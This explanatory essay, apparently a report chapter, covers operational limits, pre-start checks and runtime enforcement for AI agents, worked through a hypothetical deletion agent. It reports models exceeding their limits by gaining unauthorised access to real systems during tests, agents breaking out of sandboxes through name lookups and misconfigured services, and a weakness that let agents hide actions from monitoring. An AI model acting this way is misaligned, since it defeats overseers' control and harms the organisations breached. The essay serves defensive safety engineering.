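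Limiting the number of actions isn't enough if some do more damage than others. The deletion agent's limit of 1,000 has this flaw because it assumes that staff spend the whole 480-minute day restoring deleted records, which take 60 ÷ 125 = 0.48 minutes each. Suppose a wrong merge takes 3 minutes to repair. If the agent makes 500 wrong deletions, repairing them takes 240 minutes, which leaves enough time to repair only 80 wrong merges. A better limit would be 480 minutes of repair work, with each deletion and merge counted by the time it takes to repair.

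*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a similar budget for military agents. Every action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (fully irreversible, such as transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon). When the running total reaches a limit set by the commander, people have to authorise the agent again. But ten actions scored at 0.1 use up as much of the budget as one authorisation to release a weapon. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow for separate accounts when harms such as lost money and lost data have no common unit. The deletion company would also need separate accounts, because no amount of repair time makes up for sending one customer's birth date to another.

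Whether an action is permitted sometimes depends on which earlier actions the agent took, which a running total would not show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes violations that are evident from a single command, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, from those recognisable only from earlier events. Those events may include another agent's actions. In one case in *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), one agent reads a contact's phone number and another writes it in calendar notes.

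The entry on data flows therefore has to name sources and destinations across all the agents, and somebody has to record what each agent has read. Doshi and colleagues point out that software often adds a tool's output to the model's context, where it can influence everything the model does afterwards. Once the deletion agent has read a customer's birth date, any free text it writes later in the session might contain the date.

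### Limits on things nobody can observe directly

The deletion company needs the person on call to be alert but cannot measure alertness directly, so the envelope must specify something measurable in its place. Vehicle regulators had the same problem with drivers and used signs such as blinking and head movement. The company uses the answer to a test alert, which is weaker evidence because someone who answers at 10 p.m. may be asleep by midnight. Repeating the alert every half hour would help, though it would annoy the person somewhat.

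Nobody knows how many deletions were wrong until someone checks the records, so the company counts all of them. This count can overstate the damage from deletions but can't understate it. The charge in the purchasing simulation, which estimates what the company will fail to recover, can do either. It is too low if the software puts an order in the wrong category, or if many orders go bad together when the estimate assumed they were independent. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore promise only that the total charges will stay within the budget. Whether the actual loss stays within it depends on how accurate the estimates are.

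The reading should also come from a source the agent can't influence. In the purchasing simulation's design, a trusted registry assigns each action a category, and any action it can't identify gets the most expensive category that might apply. Cuneo and colleagues distinguish an agent's account of its actions from the authoritative record, so an agent's report that it has sent a payment is accepted only once it matches the bank's record. The deletion agent's count already meets this requirement because the checker keeps it.

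Each stand-in is an assumption, and it belongs in the last row of the table along with the circumstances in which it would mislead.

### Where four proposals get their limits

Khlaaf's proposal is the oldest. She wrote it in 2023, although it appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026. Khlaaf extends the operational design domain from automated driving to AI in general, because she thinks nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. Her taxonomy has five categories:

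- the application or domain, such as health or law;
- the users and other people involved, including those who label data or review outputs;
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm may arise, such as training data or an interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability;
- assets, such as data, computing power and money.

An assessor goes through combinations of these and asks what could go wrong. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers in patients with some skin tones because its training data under-represents them. Her hazard analysis therefore starts from the domain, whereas the deletion company's limits result from such an analysis.

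Her categories could still have helped the company. Its analyst treated it as a coincidence that two customers were called Ana Costa. Someone working through the protected characteristics might have noticed that an agent matching people by name will probably confuse customers more often in communities where a few surnames are very common. But the taxonomy contains no numerical limits and doesn't cover what to do when the system leaves its domain.

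*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) derives limits from an *ontology*, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules. Its Agent Operational Envelope has five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties that must always hold, regulations, and a level of autonomy. The first four come from the ontology, and the autonomy level comes from the agent's configuration. In the paper's example, a compliance agent at a financial firm may flag suspicious transactions and file reports on them but may not approve loans. It must never tell customers that it has reported them.

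Tuan and Sanyal define an agent as compliant if every step it takes satisfies the permissions, subject areas, safety properties and regulations. A limit such as 1,000 deletions fits this definition only if the description of each step includes a running count. They also sketch a logic for rules that span several steps, such as a requirement to eventually file a report on any transaction above $10,000.

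The paper leaves teams of agents to future work. One idea it mentions is to give a team the intersection of its members' envelopes, meaning only what every envelope permits. This would not protect the deletion company. Two instances of its agent have identical envelopes, so the intersection is the same envelope, and each could still delete the record the other had chosen to keep.

A "Trust Certificate" ties the approval to a particular version of the code, model and ontology, and the certificate expires. Under Tuan and Sanyal's illustrative thresholds, an agent that passes at least 95% of its tests is approved, and one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's approval. Like any component rating, a single pass rate doesn't show how a failure would affect the whole system. An agent could pass 95 tests out of 100 and fail the five in which there is no backup.

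Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, compares an agent to a new employee who needs a job description. The Agentic Job Description covers the agent's mission, workplace, scope of authority, reference material and method of evaluation. Park derives these from requirements, meaning the changes someone wants to make in the world. The approach builds on Michael Jackson's theory of Problem Frames, which describes software by how it interacts with its surroundings.

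In one of Park's two conceptual examples, an agent that looks after industrial equipment may stop a machine immediately but needs a manager's approval to restart it. This distinction is sensible, and a list of permitted actions without conditions would miss it. The agent then uses sensor data to confirm that the machine has stopped turning, but no entry in the example requires the sensor to be working. Such a requirement is easy to overlook when the analysis starts from what the agent should achieve.

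Cuneo and colleagues' Agent Operating Envelope comes closest to the ten items above. They start from an organisation's objectives, its obligations and the risks to both. The envelope sets permitted and prohibited actions, approvals, accounts, data, tools, resource budgets, how long the permission lasts, and when to escalate or revoke it. Whoever authorises the agent must also consider concurrent actions, their order and their combined effect. In one of their examples, an agent permitted to invest must not spend money reserved for a bill.

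The framework includes no method for calculating a limit. The banking assistant uses the bank's existing transaction limits. Nobody has tested the framework in a real deployment.

| | Khlaaf | Tuan and Sanyal | Park | Cuneo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and domain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People and roles | Yes | Autonomy level only | Yes | Yes |
| Actions and bounds | Empty | Actions, few bounds | Yes | Yes |
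| Data and flows | Types of data only | Some disclosure rules | Sources only | Yes |
| Network and credentials | Interfaces only | Empty | Systems only | Yes |
| Number, length, rate, spending | Empty | Empty | Spending only | Yes |
| Condition of safeguards | Empty | Empty | Empty | In the banking example |
| Response to a breach | Empty | Pause, undo or escalate | In the examples | Escalate or revoke |
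| Versions | Empty | In the certificate | Empty | In the supporting record |
| Assumptions and evidence | Risk ratings | Test results | Proof of task completion | In the supporting record |

The emptiest row is the condition of safeguards, which was also what PocketOS lacked.

### Covering regulations and covering hazards

Of the four proposals, only Tuan and Sanyal's includes an experiment. They tested whether an ontology helps a language model write better tests for agents, a narrower question than whether an envelope prevents losses. The model wrote test scenarios for five settings, such as healthcare in the United States and banking in Vietnam, using one of four kinds of information each time. It wrote three sets of 30 scenarios for each combination of setting and information, or 1,800 in total. Another run of the same model then judged how many of 125 regulatory requirements the scenarios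 covered and how many of 25 deliberately introduced faults they could catch.

| Information given to the model | Requirements covered | Faults the tests should catch | Faults caught in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| Five user personas and six kinds of situation | 33% | 57% | 53% |
| Text extracts from the ontology | 45% | 64% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48% | 55% | 40% |

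The ontology's advantage over personas, 48.3% against 33.1%, was statistically significant and recurred with two other models. After correction for multiple comparisons, its advantages over plain prompting (where the model was given only the role and industry) and over the text extracts were not significant. The ontology's structure may therefore add little once a model has the relevant text. Even the best result left more than half of the requirements untested, whereas Tuan and Sanyal's certificate requires 95% coverage.

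The tests with the highest coverage of regulations also caught the fewest faults, though that may be chance. The differences in the faults that tests should catch were not significant, and the ontology's drop from 55% to 40% did not recur with the other two models. Still, the pilot provides no evidence that covering more regulations catches more faults. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge this and other weaknesses. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

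The two measures could diverge. Coverage of regulations is the share of listed rules that at least one test addresses, which is easy to calculate because the list exists before anyone looks at the system. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a system can cause a loss. A single test can also be enough to cover a very broad rule. For example, a test in which a stranger asks for a customer's address would count towards a rule that personal data must be kept secure. The two instances that delete each other's surviving records would arguably break the same rule, but no test would have covered that case.

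Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent that screened new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The software that converted names to the Latin alphabet was dropping the accents from Vietnamese names. The regulation was in force and the agent's task included applying it, so a test with an unaccented name could have passed. Their simulation caught the fault, but a coverage figure alone would not show whether a set of tests included accented names.

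More regulations wouldn't close this gap. An agent that passes every regulatory test has only met a specification, and, as Khlaaf also stresses, a system can meet its specification and still do harm.

Regulations can also impose requirements that a hazard analysis would not identify. Cuneo and colleagues include the European Union's AI Act among their bank's obligations because it requires some systems to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The deletion company may need the same notice in its emails to European customers, a requirement its analyst would not have found by working backwards from lost records, leaked details and interrupted service.

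## What must be verified before an agent is switched on?

A written envelope protects people only if someone compares it with the system that is about to run. The company with the deletion agent has to make this comparison when it approves a new or changed system, when it activates the agent for a run, and when it considers restarting after a breach.

### Approval, activation and restart

*Approval* is a decision about the design. The company decides whether the system it built matches the one its analyst studied and whether the limits are right, much as a chemical plant does in its pre-startup review. This may take days but is rarely needed. AI developers make similar decisions about whole models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a required safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to outsiders. OpenAI also required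 an alignment evaluation of Astra before wider use inside the company.

*Activation* depends on conditions at the time. Even if the design is sound and the approval is current, the backup may have failed overnight or the person on call may be ill. Software can do most of the checking in a few minutes. A lane-keeping system under UN Regulation 157 runs similar checks each time the driver switches it on.

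*Restart* after a breach requires more than first activation does, because a condition can become true again before anyone has dealt with the reason it failed. Suppose the backup disk fills up and the agent stops. Somebody deletes a few large files, the next backup works, and by evening every activation condition holds, but the disk will fill up again in a month. Before restarting the agent, the company should know why the condition failed and have some evidence that the repair works.

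One way to get that evidence is to recreate the original failure with the repair in place. When OpenAI redeployed a model for long-running tasks in July 2026, it replayed a small set of sessions where the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards added. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. A replay covers only failures the company already knows about, so it is a minimum check.

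### What can go wrong at the start

Each time the deletion agent starts, software reassembles it from configuration files, stored credentials, a model supplied over the network and whatever earlier runs left behind. The result may differ from what the company approved. The supplier may have replaced the model without changing its name. An engineer investigating a fault may have set the policy checker to record violations without blocking them, and left it that way. Such settings have legitimate uses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulated test that the company ran with safeguards in "observation-only mode" to see what the models would do.

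Old credentials, notes and commands can persist too. A token that gave last week's job access to the whole database may still be in a folder the agent can read. If the agent keeps notes between runs, it may have a note that the northern region is a test copy, which was true in March but no longer is. Commands from a stopped run may still be waiting in the database's queue.

The checker has to take its count of deletions from a stored log, because a count kept in working memory resets to zero when the checker restarts. If it restarted after 600 deletions, the agent could delete another 1,000 without the count ever exceeding its limit. Staff would then face up to 1,600 repairs, or nearly 13 hours of work.

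A safeguard may also be off without anybody noticing. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, citing the company's risk report, that the filters did not run on contractors' chats for the next eleven months. A filter that is off raises no alarms, so it looks the same as a working filter with nothing to catch. Testing each route to the model with a request that the filters should block would probably have exposed the gap.

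### Why starting should be harder than continuing

As with a reactor, delaying a start usually does less harm than stopping midway. Stopping the deletion agent midway could leave its records half merged. The company can therefore set stricter conditions at the start, and it needs to, because those conditions must keep holding until the agent finishes or reaches a safe state.

Take the rule that the agent may delete records only if a restore-tested backup is less than 24 hours old. A run lasts up to two hours, and the person on call may need 15 minutes to stop it. At the start, then, the backup should be no older than

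24 − 2 − 0.25 = 21.75 hours.

The nightly backup dates from 2 a.m. At 11 p.m. it is 21 hours old, so the agent may start. At midnight it is 22 hours old, so the run that began at 11 may continue, but a new one should not start. A run that began at midnight could still be in progress at 2 a.m., when the backup passes its age limit and the checker starts refusing deletions. By then the agent might have merged some records without deleting the duplicates, and the company would have to block emails to those customers until it had another tested backup.

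The backup's age counts from the start of copying, since the copy contains no later changes. If copying and testing take two hours, the company has no valid backup between 2 a.m. and 4 a.m., and the agent can start only between 4 a.m. and 11:45 p.m. That gap isn't obvious from the envelope's wording, "less than 24 hours old".

The margin has to cover the time the agent needs to reach a safe state, and completing the whole job is only one way to do that. If the agent were designed to finish each pair of records before starting the next, it could stop cleanly within about a minute. It would then need less margin, so the company could let it start later in the evening and do less work.

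An interrupted run is an awkward exception, because restarting the agent may be the quickest way to deal with the half-merged records. The company could approve a recovery task in advance that lets the agent list those records and block emails about them, but not delete anything. Otherwise somebody will be tempted to relax the ordinary conditions while customers are waiting.

### Six checks for the deletion agent

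The tests, times and roles in this table are invented, but they follow from the limits the analyst derived. "Nobody" means that no one may start the agent without a pass.

| Condition | Test | How long the result is valid | Who may waive it | If the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other instance is active | Take an exclusive lock on the data partition; look for open sessions and queued commands | While the new instance holds the lock | Nobody; the database administrator may clear an old lock after ending its session | No start on that partition |
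| The backup is restorable | Restore it on a spare machine; compare record counts with those logged during copying; open a sample of records | Until the backup is 24 hours old, or 21.75 hours for a new start | Nobody | Make and test another backup first |
| The agent has only the intended credentials | Search everything it can read for credentials; ask each issuer what they allow | This run, unless somebody issues or changes one | Head of security, for one run, if the extra credential gives no access to customer data or backups | Revoke the credential, or no start |
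| The agent can reach only the intended network addresses | From inside its sandbox, try to reach the backups, an outside server that the company owns, and an outside name-lookup service | This run, unless somebody changes the network | Nobody | No start |
| The policy checker blocks violations | Send a forbidden deletion of a dummy record, then a permitted one, by the agent's own route | This run, unless the checker restarts | Nobody | No start |
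| The person on call is available | Send a test alert; the person opens the stop control and acknowledges | 30 minutes, then another alert | Nobody; the operations manager may name a trained substitute | Try the substitute, otherwise no start |

The order of the checks matters a little. Taking the lock first prevents another instance from starting while the remaining checks run. The test alert comes last because its result expires soonest. The restore test is slow, but the company needs to run it only once for each backup.

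Several of these tests measure an effect, even though reading a setting would be easier. Attempting a connection from inside the sandbox shows what the agent can reach, including anything the firewall was intended to block but doesn't. The attempt should include name lookups, in which a computer requests the numerical address behind a web address, because a network that blocks ordinary web traffic may still let them out. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this route connected a research model at OpenAI to an outside chatbot during training in September 2026.

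The test of credentials includes asking the issuer what a token allows, because only the issuer can settle that. Checking a list of what the company meant to give the agent would not be enough. According to its founder, PocketOS did not know that its token could delete data.

The planted violation uses a dummy record so that nothing is lost if the checker fails the test. The test also includes a permitted deletion, because a checker that had crashed and was refusing everything would otherwise appear to work. Passing shows that the checker is on and connected to the agent's commands. It is not evidence that the checker misses fewer than 3% of violations, a claim that still depends on the earlier test of 1,000 commands.

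A waiver makes sense only if someone who isn't waiting for the results of the run can explain how else the company is controlling the hazard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example of overrides going wrong. Automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

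In the last column, an unclear result counts as a failure. OpenAI made the same choice in Control Room, a service that must give permission before the company's research systems generate a model's output. The Insider reports that if Control Room breaks down, all model requests stop until it recovers. OpenAI applied this rule first to research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to the rest within days. The drawback is that a fault in the control service also stops harmless work. The deletion company could reduce this disruption by approving a second mode in which the agent only lists suspected duplicates, using a read-only credential.

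### Tests that began from a false assumption

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers six runs, which the company found by reviewing 141,006 runs. The six took place in, or interacted with, an environment belonging to Irregular, a firm that tests models for Anthropic. Each was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of information.

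The false assumption was that the machines had no internet access. Anthropic told the model this in its prompt, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either knowing. Anthropic lists "careful validation of all internet access paths" before the tests among the measures that would have helped. A single attempt to reach an outside server from inside the machines might have been enough to reveal the open connection.

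Two other assumptions were false in some of the runs. In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website, which someone could have found by looking up the name. In two of the incidents, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target. Trying the exercise beforehand from the same starting point could have revealed the problem.

The missing check mattered more because another safeguard was off on purpose. Anthropic runs these tests without the filters it puts on released models, to measure what the underlying model can do. It says this is safe only if the environment confines the model. The activation rule should therefore have required someone to show that the network was closed before anyone could start a model without filters. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic found it in late July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach.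 The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by the end of August it described them as both. A network test would have prevented the access without changing the models, so it would address only the operational failure. Approval tests can help address the alignment failure. Anthropic reports that it saw no warning of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits, and that it has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution.

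A system can also pass an activation check and still be unsafe. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that one of the same Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a network probe would have returned the expected result. Whether the permitted conditions were too wide is a question for the approval stage.

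Routine connection attempts can also miss unknown flaws. OpenAI's sandbox had a flaw that nobody knew about before the Hugging Face breach, and a routine attempt would presumably have made the sandbox appear closed. Finding such a flaw requires actually trying to break out.

### What developers require before work resumes

Anthropic paused its outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. Its August post describes what it did before restarting them. A classifier, a program that sorts activity into acceptable and suspect, now blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the command runs. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and searched recent transcripts for faulty configurations. It found several that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

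It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to:

- verify before each evaluation that the sandbox has no outside connection except to the model itself;
- have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds;
- confirm that the exercise has a solution;
- state in the prompt what is out of bounds, as an instruction and not as a description.

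The last item means writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the description becomes false and the model may reason from it. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic wants to determine with the partner whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds.

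Anthropic restarted its paused work in stages. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Most of this had resumed by the end of August, but some tasks were still waiting for a manual review and others for a better classifier. Anthropic did something similar in April, when it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged over 10% of the tasks, and reinstated each of those only after it was repaired.

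OpenAI likewise set conditions for particular pieces of work. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level for hacking in its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards during development at that level, even if the company has no plans to release the model. OpenAI paused any internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools.

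Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some of Astra's training and testing met the requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. The model was the same in both groups, but its surroundings differed. A component rating still played a part, because the judgement about Astra's hacking ability determined which requirements applied. A company can reasonably use a rating to decide how strong the surroundings need to be, but it still has to check them. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

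In September, OpenAI proposed a more general rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

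卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a procedure in which someone else on the team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the people responsible for the training have to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If a new flaw might invalidate the argument, the company must immediately carry out a plan to pause all the affected runs. The dissent report seems especially useful because a hazard analysis can look complete while missing a variable, and the people who wrote the analysis are badly placed to notice.

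The proposal covers reinforcement learning but not the deployment of models, inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*) thinks that carrying it out in full would be a large improvement but would not make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. For the deletion agent, this would mean investigating a blocked command before the next run. That would be excessive for every blocked command, but if the agent tried to reach the backups, the company would want to know why before restarting it.

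OpenAI had by then paused training again after the September incident with the outside chatbot. It restarted on 1 October, 11 days after pausing. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environment during the pause. They found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting. Attacking the containment gives stronger evidence than inspecting its settings, but this evidence came from the company that wanted to restart.

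Outside verification has lagged behind OpenAI's own fixes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this as of 22 October. A reactor operator, by contrast, needs the regulator's agreement to restart after the reactor breaches a safety limit.

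By November, OpenAI had adopted a fixed condition that its most advanced models have no live internet access during training. The Insider reports that every task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification in Control Room. Software can therefore check for approval at each activation, but it can confirm only that a justification exists, not that it still matches the system.

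OpenAI's most recent proposal would require developers across the industry to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass set levels of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026). OpenAI would define these levels mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make its agents considerably more capable without reaching a level that triggers the requirement.

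## How are the limits enforced while the agent runs?

To enforce limits such as stopping at 1,000 deletions or never deleting without a tested backup, the deletion company needs software outside the model that can block a command before it reaches the database. If the limits were only in the agent's instructions, the model would probably follow them most of the time, but when it didn't, the database would carry out the forbidden deletion like any other.

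Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured the difference this makes at a simulated airline help desk. The model was told to follow the airline's written rules, but the tools carried out any correctly formatted command, including cancellations the rules forbade. In 78% of the failures by GPT-4o mini, a small model, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

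The researchers then added *gates*, small programs that compare a proposed command with the airline's records. A gate contains no language model and either allows the command or rejects it and gives the agent a reason. With four gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. Even with the stronger GPT-5.2, the gates blocked commands in 43 of 250 runs. In one task, the user gave false information to obtain a cancellation. Smaller models handled this correctly in all 16 runs with gates, but in at most one of 16 without them. The gate helped because it looked up the booking instead of relying on what the user said.

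Gates can also be wrong. A gate for baggage rules was right in only 2 of 42 cases, although the cancellation gate, which produced nearly all the gain, was right all 161 times it blocked a command. Gates added nothing in a retail test where the tools already refused forbidden commands. If a company controls the tool, building the limit into it may be simplest.

A gate can apply a rule only if the command and the current records contain enough information to check it. It can check that a backup is less than 24 hours old, but it can't determine whether two customers called Ana Costa are the same person.

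### From requirements to rules for a calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues worked out how to get from a hazard analysis to enforceable rules, using the calendar agent that told colleagues about a medical appointment. They adapted STPA by listing the people affected and what each of them values, then turning each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at a meeting value timely notice, so hearing late about a change is also a loss. They then asked which behaviour could lead to each loss, and arrived at two requirements:

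- Notification emails contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user authorises it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies everyone else attending.

Software can't check requirements that use words like "essential" or "promptly", so the researchers turned them into two more exact rules. The first limits data flow. All details of an event are private from people who aren't attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. The second requires the agent to follow each change to an event directly with one email to every attendee.

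The data-flow rule treats the appointment's details as private from the colleagues because they were not attending, whether the appointment is for a medical treatment or a haircut. Nobody has to interpret the title to apply the rule, whereas a language model that screened outgoing emails would have had to recognise the title as sensitive.

The researchers enforce the rules in four tiers:

| Tier | What the software does | Calendar example |
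|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses automatically | Private data going into an email |
| Require | Insists on a step | One email per attendee after each change |
| Allow | Proceeds without asking | The first notification to each attendee |
| Confirm | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

The tiers can conflict. One cautious policy suggested would block every email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so this policy would stop it from sending the notifications that the ordering rule requires. Another suggested policy avoids this problem by hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

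These rules depend on labels for tools and data. The researchers propose requiring every MCP tool to have labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is, and whether its outputs are verified. Software could then stop data labelled "private" from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when a label is "unsure". The rules would not work if the labels were false, so the researchers suggest that companies use only trusted suppliers or require someone to certify the labels.

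The design was checked in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, which comes with a program that searches for violations. Without the rules, the search quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people.

This check searched every sequence in a bounded model up to a fixed size, so it could miss a leak that needs a longer sequence. It involved no real AI model, calendar or user, and the software to intercept actual tool calls was still future work in January 2026.

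### Rule systems that have run

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) intercepts an agent's actions and applies rules to them. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer (the trigger), if the recipient is not a family member (the check), the software prompts the user to approve the transfer (the response). Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the model reconsider. Applying the rules takes milliseconds.

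In a test with risky coding tasks, the agent tried to run 422 programs, 58 of which did not contain the flaw being tested. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or about 91%. In a simulated household, the rules prevented every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 59% to 54%. However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, compared with all eight for the handwritten rules.

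*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that most such systems come with their own benchmark. Developers mostly test these systems against attacks. AgentSpec did less well in *Soteria* (2026), where He, Desai and colleagues tested it on customer service and computer tasks. Depending on the model and the benchmark, agents using it broke no rules in 47% to 93% of the tasks, but this includes tasks they failed to complete. They never completed more than 56% of a benchmark's tasks without a violation. He, Desai and colleagues were comparing AgentSpec with their own system, so they had an interest in the result.

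In the Soteria system, the agent first writes a plan, and software tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules. A monitor then checks each command as the agent works. There were no violations across 207 tasks and four models, but this was almost certain to happen because the same formal rules determined what the monitor blocked and what counted as a violation. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

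Soteria raised the share of airline tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed without a violation to 88%, compared with 56% for the best alternative. It also raised the cost per task to $0.80, from about $0.32 without safeguards. On a set of long computer tasks, Opus completed 19% with Soteria and 30% without safeguards, but more than half of the tasks it completed without safeguards involved violations.

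The plan helps because blocking a command doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, one agent repeatedly triggered the same gate and never completed the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the checker, which intervened in up to 94% of episodes. After an intervention, the agents completed at most 21% of tasks, and almost none in the harder retail setting. Checking also at least doubled the amount of text the models processed. These were small open models that checked their own work, so stronger ones would probably recover more often.

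Blocking also can't make an agent take a step it has skipped. A monitor can refuse a calendar email that contains private data, but if the agent changes a meeting and then stops without sending a notice, the monitor has no command to refuse. Soteria checks in advance that every route through the plan includes the required follow-up, and checks again at the end that nothing is outstanding. The calendar company could also have an ordinary program send a standard notice if the agent doesn't.

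Checking rules about the order of actions depends on a record of what has already happened. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker may be able to write into that record. For example, the deletion agent must copy a customer's order history before deleting the duplicate customer record, so the checker should look for the copy in the database rather than rely on the agent's notes.

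### Setting the trigger level

A monitor that watches the agent and stops it after the fact needs a trigger level below the hard limit, like the protection settings on a reactor. The trigger level is

hard limit − (maximum rate × total delay).

The deletion company's alarm at 700 came from this subtraction, with a person stopping a slow agent. Suppose the company now removes the cap of 20 deletions a minute, and the agent can delete 50 records a second. In the 15 minutes that the person on call may need, it could delete 45,000. The company therefore has a program watch the database log and cancel the agent's credential. The total delay is five seconds:

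- up to two seconds until the program next reads the log;
- one second to count the deletions;
- one second to cancel the credential;
- one second for the database to finish commands it has already accepted.

At 50 records per second, the agent can delete 250 records in five seconds, so with a limit of 1,000, the trigger has to be at 750. The calculation needs the highest rate and the longest delay. If the delay is usually two seconds but sometimes five, a trigger based on two seconds would be at 900, and the agent would reach 1,150 when the delay was five seconds.

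If ten agents work in parallel, each on its own part of the database, together they can delete 500 records a second, or 2,500 in five seconds. The company couldn't stop them in time even if the first deletion set off the alarm.

| Arrangement | Deletions before the stop takes effect | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 5-second delay | 250 | 750 |
| Ten agents, 5-second delay | 2,500 | None |
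| Ten agents, each capped at 10 deletions a second, 5-second delay | 500 | 500 |
| Ten agents, 1-second delay | 500 | 500 |

Giving each agent its own monitor with a trigger at 750 would make things worse. Each agent could reach 1,000 deletions, for a total of 10,000, which staff would need ten working days to repair.

A checker that counts each deletion before allowing it has no such delay and can refuse the 1,001st. But all ten agents have to share one count. If ten copies of the checker each read a count of 999 at the same moment, each allows one more deletion and the total reaches 1,009. The company can prevent this by having the database check and update the count in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The company would still want the monitor, which would keep a separate count from the database log, in case someone has misconfigured the checker.

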